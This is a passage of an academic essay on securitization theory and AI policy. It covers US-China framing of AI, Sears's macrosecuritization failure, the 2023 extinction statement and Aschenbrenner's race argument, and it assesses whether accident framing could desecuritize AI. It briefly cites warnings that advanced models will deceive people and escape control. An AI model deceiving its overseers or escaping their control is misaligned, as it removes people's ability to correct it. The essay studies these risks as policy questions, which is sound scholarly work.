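The most direct study of the Chinese case, *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021), covers policy before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Zeng examined the central government's official statements on AI and argued that Beijing was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public.

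Beijing's audience was local officials and companies, which it wanted to put effort into a national goal, whereas Macron asked French citizens to accept restrictions during the pandemic. Zeng attributed the appeal of security language to old anxieties about China's technology, the regime's concern for its own security and growing competition among great powers. He thought the language worked on its domestic audience but could make the AI industry more inward-looking and nationalist, and so damage China's ambition to lead.

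In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng describes how ChatGPT raised concern in China about losing ground to the United States and about the effect of such a system on ideology and the regime. The government responded with rules on generative AI meant to preserve domestic stability. ChatGPT thus seemed to endanger two referent objects, China's position among the powers and its political system, rather than humanity.

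Each government can also cite the other's security measures as evidence of hostility. In March 2025 the United States added 80 companies to its export control list, more than 50 of them based in China, and said they had sought advanced AI, supercomputing and quantum technology for military purposes. *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presented the decision as part of an American effort to suppress China's technology.

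### Securitization above the state

The Copenhagen School explained why states dominate these arguments. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver recall the school's earlier view that most securitization takes place at a "middle level", among states and other large political groups. Such groups can easily present one another as threats, but it is much harder to find an audience for a claim made on behalf of one individual or the whole world. A president can address a national public and ask a legislature for money and powers, but nobody holds an equivalent office for humanity.

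Buzan and Wæver thought this left out something important above the middle level, and they introduced the term "macrosecuritization" to describe it. A macrosecuritization is a claim about a danger so large that it organizes many smaller securitizations beneath it. They call the whole pattern of connected claims a "security constellation."

The Cold War is the standard example, and its effects reached very small communities. In *Greenland in Arctic Security*, Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad (2024) describe some of these effects at Thule Air Base, which the United States built in northwestern Greenland. The confrontation between the two blocs justified the base, which compromised Danish sovereignty over the island. The forced relocation that followed threatened the identity of the Indigenous Inughuit and the livelihoods of their hunters.

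A macrosecuritization can also make local rivalries less important. France and Germany were at war in 1945, but ten years later France and West Germany were in the same alliance because both feared the Soviet Union. The idea appeals to people who worry about AI because the rivalry between the United States and China might matter less if every government came to see uncontrolled AI as the greater danger.

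But a claim can be global in scale without uniting the world. The Cold War macrosecuritization divided it because each bloc regarded the other as the threat. A warning about a pandemic or an asteroid is different because the danger is not another state. People have described AI both as the decisive weapon in a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism and as a danger to everyone.

### Sears on why great powers fail to act

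Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states have so rarely taken extraordinary action to protect humanity. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). He used "macrosecuritization failure" to mean that someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue calls it an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger.

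Sears surveyed about ten such episodes, including nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change. He studied three in depth: the 1942–1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the 1968–1972 negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

In each case he found two competing accounts of security, one with humanity as its referent object, which supported restraint and cooperation, and one with the nation as its referent object, which supported military strength. No world government can speak or act for humanity, so the outcome depended on the great powers. A macrosecuritization could succeed when they agreed that humanity was in danger, but when national security came first, each government put its own power ahead of the common danger.

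Sears names three conditions that determine which account prevails. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, since governments are more anxious about rivals when their relative strength is changing. The second is the power and interests of the people inside each country who make securitizing moves, and their influence over decision-makers. The third is what political leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when these conditions favor the account of a threat to the nation and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

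The atomic case fits all three conditions. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans meant to keep their bombs until the system was working. Soviet leaders would not give up building a bomb while the United States had one. One country held a new and decisive weapon and the other was trying to catch up, so the distribution of power was unstable. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted international control, but they had lost influence to officials who saw it as a national asset. Leaders on each side also feared the other government more than the weapon.

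Sears found that states had mostly treated AI as a source of national supremacy. In a separate paper, he proposed counting a state as a great power if its capabilities could destroy humanity. He applied this test to nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only the United States, Russia and China met it. The states whose agreement a macrosecuritization needs would then also be the ones that create the danger. Sears died in March 2023, soon after finishing his doctorate and two months before leading AI scientists and executives publicly warned of extinction from AI. His thesis therefore cannot show whether that warning moved states toward treating AI as a threat to humanity.

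His definition of failure includes the outcome, so a macrosecuritization that persuaded every government but led to useless measures would count as a failure. The failure of macrosecuritization therefore cannot explain why the danger persisted. In the case of the ozone hole, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987 while they were still rivals. No army gained an advantage from the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which may have mattered more than how anyone described the threat. If so, the prospects for AI depend heavily on how much military advantage governments expect from it.

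### The extinction warning and "Situational Awareness"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as a macrosecuritization in the grammar of threats, because it presents AI as a danger to humanity's existence and places it beside problems that have led to exceptional measures.

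That classification is debatable. The signatories named a referent object and an existential threat, but they did not ask for any particular measure, and governments can make something a priority through ordinary budgets and laws. By contrast, an open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

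The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced statements in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The participants warned of catastrophic and even existential risks to humanity, but the remedies they proposed were research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this a macrosecuritization in the grammar of risk. The statements show that a speaker can take humanity as the referent object without asking for emergency powers.

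Some Chinese institutions use similar language. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, describes AI governance as vital to humanity's future. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist in its leadership, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people and has called for attention to existential risks. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs. Still, the quotations show that the idea of AI as a danger to humanity is not confined to the West, although they do not establish that China's leaders have accepted it.

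Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who went on to found an AI investment firm, made the opposite kind of argument in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within the decade. He argued that it was a matter of national security and that the United States had to build it before China did. He expected the American government to take charge through a national effort he called "the Project".

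He acknowledged the danger of losing control of such systems, but thought researchers could solve the problem if they had time, and that only a large lead over China would give them that time. He therefore saw moving fast now as a way to make it possible to slow down later. A lead of a year or two, he wrote, would let the United States spend an extra six months on safety at the critical moment, but a lead of a month or two would not.

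Soon afterward a critic in the AI safety community used Sears's theory to criticize the essay. By the critic's count, Aschenbrenner mentioned "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three concerned the race with China and only one clearly concerned AI's danger to humanity. The critic concluded that the essay was a securitizing move, and that officials who believed its description of an inevitable race would start one.

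The critic also doubted that the United States would ever use a lead to slow down. Once officials believe that national survival depends on being first, a pause looks reckless however large their lead. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed, and Americans in the late 1950s worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that did not exist. To use its lead for safety, a government would have to desecuritize AI when the stakes seemed highest.

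Another objection starts from Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. If China's leaders believed this and saw the United States getting close to superintelligence, they might attack first, and American leaders might do the same if China were ahead. The critic thought this danger could help diplomacy. Neither state has superintelligence yet and neither can be sure of winning a race, so both might prefer an agreement that nobody builds it. A similar agreement on nuclear weapons was harder to reach in 1946 because the United States already had the bomb.

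Aschenbrenner's defenders can fairly reply that word counts do not show which danger is greater, and that he may be right to think China would not keep an agreement. Sears's own cases also suggest that appeals to humanity usually lose to appeals to the nation, so a strategy that depends on them has a poor record. The critic noted that the Baruch Plan took only about a year to draft and negotiate, but that year ended without an agreement. The critique convincingly challenges the claim that a race is inevitable and the assumption that a government could easily stop racing once it was ahead, but it does not show that the United States and China could agree on a pause.

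### How far their audiences have agreed

Warnings that AI threatens humanity have reached senior politicians. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also discuss SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made companies legally liable for certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

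Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They worry that these stories already shape policy and draw attention away from present harms, such as the power of large technology companies. Their examples show influence on political debate, but speeches are not exceptional measures. The bill's safety tests and liability rules would also have been normal politics, even if Newsom had signed it. Under the Copenhagen School's criterion, the attempt to securitize AI on behalf of humanity has won acceptance for its language but very little for extraordinary action.

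The framing of AI as a threat to the nation has gone further than the framing of it as a threat to humanity. American officials have restricted sales of advanced technology to named Chinese companies, citing military danger, and the Department of Homeland Security has taken on a larger role in overseeing AI. The Chinese government has made AI part of its own security. Most of the American steps used existing powers. Bigo would still count them as securitization, but for the Copenhagen School the clearest case is a rival's access to AI, not AI in general. Officials treat that access as a military danger, while companies continue to sell AI to the public under ordinary law.

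### When protecting the nation also protects others

Sears describes the two kinds of securitization mainly as competing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the two kinds sometimes reinforce each other. Drawing on Buzan and Wæver, they distinguish positive links between the national and global levels, in which states share a threat, from negative links, in which states see each other as the threat.

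Biological weapons are their main example of a positive link. Suppose the US government fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. It could require American developers to limit what their models reveal about biology, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders more carefully. These rules would be meant to protect Americans, but they would also make people elsewhere safer because viruses cross borders. Other governments have the same interest, because no state wants private groups to acquire weapons that only states have had.

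National calculations also preceded the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended its own biological weapons program in 1969, partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the convention opened for signature in 1972. The precedent is seriously flawed, however, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly continued a very large program.

Even a purely competitive measure can help other countries. An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If the United States required companies to protect their weights from China, the weights would also be harder for criminals and terrorists to steal. But the secrecy that keeps out thieves can also keep out foreign inspectors, whom an agreement between rivals might need. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not discuss this possible drawback.

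The more familiar links between framing AI as a threat to the nation and framing it as a threat to humanity are negative. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from AI will probably give the technology to its armed forces and spend more on the race, and its developers may take less care. In the extreme case, a state that feared falling permanently behind might attack a rival's data centers.

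Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than the threat officials have in mind and the measures they adopt. An American official who fears losing control of an AI system can find a Chinese official with the same fear, even though each cares only about their own country. An official whose main fear is that the other country will get the system first has much less to discuss with its officials. This difference explains the biological weapons case better than a simple contest between nation and humanity does. Apart from that case, the examples are mostly hypothetical, and in practice officials often hold both fears at once.

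Cooperation and rivalry can also continue side by side without much effect on each other. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) draws on Tom Casier's research on EU-Russia relations, where trade and energy ties survived a deep political crisis. Similarly, American and Chinese engineers could agree on technical standards while their governments competed over military AI. But the example is also a reason not to expect too much from such cooperation, because Europe's purchases of Russian gas did not change Moscow's strategic thinking about NATO.

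### Who would speak for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are unsure about the view taken so far, that securitization on behalf of humanity would be the safer kind if states accepted it. Corry proposed the term riskification. Their article responds to Sears's earlier proposal for a security policy centered on the survival of humankind. They credit him with being the first in the study of existential risk to use an explicit theory of security, but question what his policy would permit.

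Some critics object to describing AI as a threat to "humanity". Europeans once excluded colonized peoples from humanity by calling them savages, and governments have justified wars by claiming to defend civilization. Treating humanity as a single threatened group also hides that some people do far more than others to create a danger, and that some are more exposed to it.

Hobson and Corry also worry about combining security with risk, as Aradau and van Munster did when writing about counter-terrorism policy. If every condition that might lead to human extinction justifies exceptional measures, those measures have no natural limit. Hobson and Corry point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which considers worldwide surveillance as a way to stop people from developing technologies that could destroy civilization.

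Hobson and Corry also doubt that the language of security will change character when the referent object shifts from the nation to humanity. That language developed around sovereign states that decide for themselves when an emergency exists. Somebody would have to make that decision for humanity, and it would probably be the governments that are already most powerful. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite" within existing international hierarchies.

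The few states with the most advanced AI models could declare that anyone else who trains such a model endangers humanity. They could then monitor data centers everywhere and shut down foreign ones by force, while letting their own companies continue training such models. The policy would serve these states' interests even if the danger were real.

Lewis-Jones (2025) offers one possible reply in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, a study of nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones argues that a government that ignores humanity's survival also undermines national security, since no nation would survive the collapse of civilization. Lewis-Jones proposes better relations among the great powers and "common security", the idea that rivals can be safe only together. This argument answers those who think national security is the more realistic goal, but it does not fully answer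 Hobson and Corry, because an agreement among great powers could still leave everyone else without a say.

A stronger reply is that securitizing AI as a threat to the nation also concentrates power. Governments that do this give authority to their own security officials, and people in other countries have no standing. A claim made in humanity's name at least gives those people grounds to object when they are left out. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* notes that some scholars also credit securitization with bringing neglected problems onto the political agenda.

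How much the objection matters also depends on the measure. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and that regulators of medicines and aircraft make similar demands without invoking survival. By contrast, they think securitization would probably be needed before governments or an international agency could register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability. The question of who speaks for humanity would need an answer before anyone built such a system.

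## How an issue leaves security politics

Securitizing AI gives more power to security officials, whether they speak for a nation or for humanity. One alternative is desecuritization. Scholars have written less about it than about securitization, and they disagree about what it requires.

Lene Hansen compared the competing uses of "desecuritization" in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011). She prefers to reserve the word for moves that bring an issue into public debate, although other scholars also apply it to issues that no longer get attention. She also points out that securitization and desecuritization do not work the same way. A president can try to securitize an issue in one speech, but one who announces that something is "no longer a threat" is still talking about threats. Desecuritization usually happens as people start to treat an issue, or each other, differently, so it is hard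 to date.

### Wæver's reasons and his three options

Wæver prefers desecuritization, other things being equal, because he thinks securitization harms democracy and relations between states. Baele and Thomson quote both reasons from a 2000 paper he wrote with Carsten Bagge Laustsen. One harm to democracy, according to Hansen, is that a public that has accepted secrecy may lack the information it would need to change its mind. The worry about relations between states is the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbor mistakes this for preparation to attack and arms too, and both end up less safe.

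Security policy grew out of contests in which one government tries to impose its will on another. Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, which, Wæver wrote in 1995, takes it "out of the realm of will". He was explaining why the idea of environmental security met resistance, and he did not think this point settled the matter. But it is the best support in the original theory for expecting accident framing to calm politics, because an accident involves no opposing will to defeat.

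He also drew on Richard Moss and Barry Buzan. Moss warned that describing a problem in security language puts centralized state bodies in charge of it, including the military and intelligence services, which are poorly suited to most environmental problems. Security threats are also traditionally foreign, so a government looking for them may overlook the damage its own country does. Buzan preferred to make producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs in their ordinary decisions.

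In 2000 Wæver set out three options for people who want less security politics. They can avoid describing an issue in security terms. Wæver had earlier noted that small states often do this when they could not act on a security claim anyway, as Finland did with the Soviet Union. If an issue is already a security matter, they can choose responses that do not create security dilemmas. Fixed coastal defenses, for example, alarm neighbors less than landing ships do. They can also move the issue back into normal politics, which is desecuritization in the strict sense.

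The model for that last option was détente, the easing of tension between the Cold War blocs. Communist governments in Eastern Europe feared their own societies and regarded most contact with the West as dangerous. West Germany's chancellor, Willy Brandt, reasoned that they would relax their control only if they felt safer, so his government accepted the status quo in order to change it. Negotiators then argued over which exchanges across the border were normal and which were interference. Wæver thinks this policy softened the regimes enough to make the revolutions of 1989 possible, though he does not credit it with causing them.

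### Hansen's four forms

In **change through stabilization**, people stop discussing an issue in security terms while the larger conflict continues in the background. Hansen's example is détente. Each side has to recognize the other as legitimate, and either can securitize the issue again. Wæver wrote in the late 1980s that the East-West conflict could be managed but not solved. Critics can object that this approach props up bad governments, and Hansen agrees that its short-term consequences may be hard to justify.

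In **replacement**, one issue leaves security politics and another takes its place. Bülent Aras and Rabia Polat found that Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran had become less of a security matter while northern Iraq was becoming more of one. Andreas Behnke thinks a replacement always follows, because he agrees with the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt that a political community needs an enemy to define itself. Wæver gave a less bleak example, suggesting that European states had made their continent's violent past the thing to fear, which gave them a reason not to treat one another as threats.

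**Rearticulation** removes an issue from security politics by offering a political solution to the grievances behind it. Denmark fought wars over its southern border in 1848–50 and 1864. A referendum in 1920 redrew the border, and both countries later adopted policies to protect the minorities on each side of it. Today hardly anyone thinks of the border as a security problem. Goodwill was only part of the cause, because Germany had just lost a world war and may have accepted the referendum as the least bad outcome.

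The last form is **silencing**, in which an issue or a group disappears from security discussions without being considered elsewhere. Megan MacKenzie studied women who had fought in Sierra Leone's civil war. Aid organizations and their local partners described them as victims, camp followers and sex slaves. Male fighters counted as a danger to the peace, so they received money and training to help them return to civilian life. The women were no longer seen as a threat, so they missed out on much of this help.

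### Which form accident framing would take

If accident framing worked as its supporters hope, the result would most likely be change through stabilization. American and Chinese officials would discuss system failures as an engineering problem and keep competing over AI in other respects, much as Cold War rivals made agreements about accidents without ending the Cold War. Each government would have to accept the other as a legitimate partner, at least on this subject. The usual complaint about détente would also apply, since cooperation on failures could make a dangerous race look responsible and leave the companies and armed forces running it undisturbed.

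Rearticulation would take more than a shared account of why systems fail. Each government would have to stop fearing what the other might do with a lead in AI, perhaps because both had accepted limits on military uses and could check that the other was keeping to them. Replacement is also possible, since officials who stop naming China as the enemy might instead name terrorists or the AI systems themselves.

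Rearticulation and silencing are harder to tell apart in practice, because in both cases officials can stop making speeches about a threat, newspapers can stop covering it and specialists can take over. Hansen admits that the Danish-German border is now arguably not a political issue, and she asks whether some apparent resolutions are really silencings. The two differ in whether anyone dealt with the original grievance and whether people who still have a grievance can raise it.

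Suppressing discussion of an issue may not keep it out of security politics. After the Second World War, Yugoslavia's government suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed. The subject seemed closed for decades, but politicians revived it in the late 1980s and early 1990s to rally their audiences. Hansen suggests that the long silence may have made this easier.

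She does not think taking an issue out of public view is always a mistake. If an affordable cure for HIV/AIDS appeared and health officials began to treat the disease as a technical matter, keeping it out of political debate might protect funding and prevent politicians from targeting patients again. But this has the drawbacks of technification, as does accident framing. If engineers from two countries quietly agree on how to handle failures, an outsider may not be able to tell whether they have settled a dispute or only stopped people from arguing about it.

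### Can every issue leave?

Paul Roe doubted that an issue can always leave security politics, using the rights of national minorities, such as Hungarians in Slovakia, as his case. In *Securitization and Minority Rights*, Roe (2004) considered Jef Huysmans's proposal that people stop seeing a group as a single alien mass and instead see individuals with many identities. According to Dandrifosse's summary of the article, which has the same title, Roe thought this could work for migrants, who may be content to be treated as individuals. But a national minority wants to survive as a group, and if everyone stopped seeing it as one, it would lose the group identity its rights exist to protect. Roe therefore called desecuritization "logically impossible" in some cases and recommended managing such issues through laws that make both the minority and the majority feel secure.

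Matti Jutila replied that desecuritizing minority rights is always logically possible, though not always possible in practice, because the stories people tell about who belongs to a nation can change. For example, someone might come to be both Hungarian and Slovak. In response, Roe described what desecuritization would involve: letting minorities organize, ending secret police surveillance of them and making their demands legal again, all of which an observer can check.

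Outside help does not necessarily settle the dispute. In *European Organizations and Minority Rights in Europe*, Galbreath and McEvoy (2012) examine how the European Union and two other organizations promoted minority rights in Central and Eastern Europe. They argue that these organizations mainly wanted to prevent regional instability, so they protected minorities without giving them more political power. This helped preserve the idea that minorities were a security problem, although the organizations said they wanted the opposite.

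Military AI may resist desecuritization for a reason similar to the one Roe gives. A weapon exists to be used against an enemy, so an army that stopped thinking about enemies would have no use for it. Rivals might still manage such weapons together. Roe's argument gives less reason for pessimism about civilian AI, since legislators can debate a medical chatbot as they would any other product. That could change if governments come to see leadership in AI as part of what makes their country a great power.

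### Does arguing against a threat keep it alive?

Huysmans described what he called a normative dilemma for anyone who writes about security, including critics. If speaking of security helps to make something a security issue, a scholar who documents how politicians portray migrants as dangerous also adds to the texts that discuss migrants and danger together.

Galbreath and McEvoy summarize three strategies that Huysmans distinguished for moving an issue out of security politics. An objectivist tries to show that the alleged threat is not real. A constructivist asks how people came to see it as a threat, hoping that understanding the process will help them step back from it. A deconstructivist, using the strategy Roe discussed, tells a group's story in a way meant to stop people from seeing it as a single threatening body.

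The objectivist strategy faces the dilemma most directly. Someone who cites crime figures to show that immigrants are harmless has accepted that crime is the right way to judge immigration, and later figures may undercut the argument. Wæver similarly wrote that people can leave a security problem behind only by moving "away from" security terms. By this reasoning, an official who insists that Chinese AI is no threat to America would achieve less than one who talks about how to test software. That counts in favor of accident framing, which moves the discussion away from whether China is a threat.

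But the vocabulary may change while the policy stays the same. Hansen gives the example of politicians who say that immigrants would be "better helped in their own environments". This phrase doesn't present immigrants as a threat, yet the border controls it is used to justify can be as harsh as any defended in the name of survival. She suggests that politicians may choose such phrases because they expect less public resistance.

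Huysmans also criticized Wæver's preference for desecuritization as technical and managerial, a matter of what works better. Hansen replies that Wæver always treated desecuritization as a political choice that people are responsible for, and that he developed the idea as a peace activist who wanted room for dissidents in Eastern Europe.

### Is leaving enough?

Claudia Aradau focuses on the kind of politics an issue enters when it leaves security. *Security and the democratic scene* (2004) contrasts the slow procedures and universal rules of democracy with an exceptional politics of speed that shuts out enemies. She argues that people have to make a political choice between the two, and that scholars cannot make it for them by analyzing speeches. She favors emancipation as the goal, based on universal principles and on recognizing people who have been left out.

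Police and politicians tend to describe women trafficked for sex as victims or illegal migrants, and both descriptions treat trafficking as a problem of crime and borders. Aradau proposed calling the women workers. Workers can claim wages and legal protection, so this description gives the women something to demand as well as no longer presenting them as part of a threat.

Behnke answered that there is "no way out", since communities will always find new enemies. Hansen is more sympathetic to Aradau, replying that desecuritization should mean a return to open debate, which would already contain much of the democratic politics that Aradau wants. Hansen's definition works, but real cases often fall short of it. Accident framing could pass a weak test of desecuritization, which requires only that there be no enemy and no emergency powers, and still fail Aradau's if the people whom AI systems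 harm have no say in which accidents count or how much risk is acceptable.

### Should a real extinction danger stay securitized?

Even Wæver never recommended desecuritizing everything. Hansen quotes him as saying that responsibility will sometimes require securitization "in order to block the worst". Roe went further in *Is securitization a negative concept* (2012), questioning the assumption that speaking of security always follows the same bad logic.

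Floyd's first criteria for a justified securitization, from 2011, require a real and existential threat, a morally legitimate referent object, and a response appropriate to the threat. She later added that a justified securitization must end once the threat has been dealt with, and that an unjust one should end at once. Wæver rejects general criteria. In Hansen's account, he thinks every political situation is unique, so the people who decide must take responsibility rather than rely on a formula. In practice the two disagree less than it seems, because anyone who takes responsibility for emergency powers still has to give reasons, and Floyd's criteria cover the obvious questions to ask.

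If advanced AI really could kill everyone, Floyd's first two conditions would hold, since humanity is a legitimate referent object if anything is. Normal politics also depends on learning from mistakes, as when a legislature replaces a weak law after people have suffered, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. Bargaining is a poor way to handle such a danger too, because the companies and governments that profit from taking the risk are well organized, and future generations have no vote. Security language can help overcome these obstacles. Stefan Elbe, whose work on HIV/AIDS Baele and Thomson discuss, found that securitizing an epidemic can raise awareness, release money and push the disease up the political agenda. Anyone who calms the discussion before governments have acted may therefore be suppressing warnings about the danger.

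This is a serious argument, and the harm emergency politics does to democracy does not answer it, because democratic procedures are of no use if the democracy does not survive. A better answer is that securitization could make this particular danger worse. Elbe also found that securitization encourages national responses at the expense of international cooperation, and moves authority from civil society to military and intelligence organizations. With AI, those organizations would be in countries that are already racing each other. They would be inclined to look for the danger abroad, although the systems most likely to get out of control may be the ones their own country's companies are building. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* uses "regressive" for security claims that make "the Other" the existential threat. A warning about extinction need not begin as a regressive claim, but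 officials whose job is to watch foreign rivals could easily turn it into one.

Normal politics can also do more than the argument implies, since governments can use ordinary law to ban a product or close a plant before anyone dies.

Floyd's requirement that a securitization end is also hard to meet for advanced AI. Once people know how to build a dangerous system, they will go on knowing it, and computers will probably get cheaper. Exceptional powers could then become permanent, as Aradau and van Munster feared would happen in counter-terrorism, unless the law that created them set an end date and required a new vote to extend them.

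Floyd's criteria could still justify emergency action if a dangerous system were about to be released and no ordinary authority could stop it in time, but they would not justify a permanent emergency. The argument for keeping extinction securitized is therefore stronger for a specific act against an imminent danger than as a general account of how governments should treat AI.

### Five working tests

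Claims that somebody has securitized or desecuritized AI are hard to check. The five working tests below are drawn from securitization theory, though none of the theorists who developed it published them as a list.

| Test | Sign of security politics | Sign of normal politics |
|---|---|---|
| What do speakers describe as under threat? | The survival of a state, a nation or humanity | Health, money, rights or other things people can lose by degrees |
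| Do they name an enemy? | A rival or group to defeat | Causes to correct, including mistakes on their own side |
| Are the measures exceptional or secret? | Emergency powers, force, or secrecy defended as necessary for survival | Published rules, ordinary budgets and review by courts |
| Who decides? | A few security officials, or experts whom outsiders cannot check | Legislators and regulators who have to answer to the public |
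| Can people weigh costs against benefits? | Survival comes first, and objections about cost seem irresponsible | People argue openly about safety, price, speed and other goals |

The threatened object and the demand for exceptional measures come from the Copenhagen School's definition. The enemy and the question of who decides reflect the two issues Hansen treats as central to security politics: the line between friend and enemy, and the openness of public debate. Trade-offs matter because a securitizing actor claims that one problem must come before all others.

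Most of the evidence about threatened objects and enemies comes from speeches, which officials can change quickly. Laws, budgets, classification rules and court cases are harder to change and are usually better evidence. If an official stops mentioning an enemy but the secret program continues, this suggests softer language, as in Hansen's immigration example, rather than desecuritization. However, secrecy alone is weak evidence that an issue is still securitized, because companies keep trade secrets under ordinary law.

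The tests also help distinguish Hansen's forms. In a silencing, the enemy and the emergency disappear, but a closed group still decides and nobody else can discuss the trade-offs. In a replacement, a new enemy takes the old one's place. Change through stabilization produces mixed results, with normal politics on one subject and security politics in the rest of the relationship. Rearticulation should move the results of all five tests toward normal politics, but identifying it also requires evidence that someone settled the original grievance.

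A test of whether an issue has left security politics can produce different results for different parts of AI policy. A government may publish its safety rules for chatbots and hold hearings on what they cost, but classify everything about its military AI systems. An analyst therefore has to specify the policy and the period before applying the test.

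## The argument that accident framing desecuritizes AI

Some people who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI hope that describing its dangers as accidents will take them out of security politics. No single author makes the whole case, but its parts appear in several proposals, and together they form an argument with five premises:

1. Security politics depends on a threatening other.
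2. An accident has no hostile author.
3. Without a hostile author, rivals share an interest in prevention, which tests, standards and incident reports can serve.
4. Officials and publics on both sides accept this description of AI danger.
5. Their acceptance changes what states do.

If all five premises are true, accident framing desecuritizes AI, at least for the dangers it covers. Premises 1 and 2 are about what security and accidents are. The other three are about how people and governments behave, so they need evidence.

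### Who makes the argument

An early version of the argument, covering premises 2 and 3, is *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It described AI as fragile technology and cited more than 1,200 reports of AI systems causing harm, from car accidents to biased hiring. In a military crisis, a weapon on high alert might mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. The commentary concluded that the two countries needed ground rules even though neither trusted the other.

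Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made a similar case after leaving office. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) lists military systems that start a conflict inadvertently, automated trading that crashes a market, and misaligned AI, meaning a system with aims its creators did not intend. He notes that arms control mostly dealt with threats between states, whereas AI also brings dangers from terrorists and misalignment, which creates different opportunities for diplomacy. But he calls these dangers national-security risks, says he worked hard to keep the American lead, and doesn't propose taking AI out of security politics. Sullivan therefore accepts premise 3 but not the conclusion.

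*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) contains the proposal closest to using accident framing as a diplomatic method. It calls for government experts to discuss a short list of risks "that can be approached as technical problems": cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures such as defective code that damages infrastructure. Only the reliability failures are accidents in the strict sense, since the others involve someone misusing a model. The experts would compare ways of testing models and reducing these risks, and neither side would have to concede anything. Each government would adopt the precautions it considered sensible, whatever the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) cites Soviet and American work on satellite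 monitoring and inspection techniques during the Cold War as a precedent.

Xiao makes a Chinese version of this argument in *Beyond the AI Race* and wants to separate governing risks from competing over capabilities. Xiao suggests talks on terminology, exercises in which both countries rehearse a system failure, and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear.

These writers mostly defend premises 2 and 3. They say less about whether security politics needs an enemy or whether a new description would change policy.

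### Security politics without an enemy

Premise 1 is false as stated. The Copenhagen School's definition of securitization does not require an enemy, and the French government securitized a virus. Climate change is a weaker counterexample, because calling it a threat has rarely led to exceptional measures.

The 2023 statement on extinction from AI named no enemy either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. These figures show that a large audience will accept a claim about human survival that blames no foreign state, though they don't show support for emergency powers.

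A defender of the argument can narrow the premise to the claim that security politics between rivals depends on each state seeing the other as the threat. Just as the French lockdown did not require anyone to treat Germany as an enemy, a government that feared its own AI systems would not have to treat China as one.

This narrower premise is plausible, but it supports only a narrower conclusion. Accident framing might lead the two governments to stop treating each other as threats while each still used secrecy and emergency powers against AI at home. That would be good for peace, but it would desecuritize their relationship over AI without desecuritizing AI itself.

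### The AI system as the adversary

Premise 2 is true of human authors, but an audience may decide that the AI system itself is hostile. Some evidence comes from "dial tests" that the research company Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Participants in these tests turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen to it.

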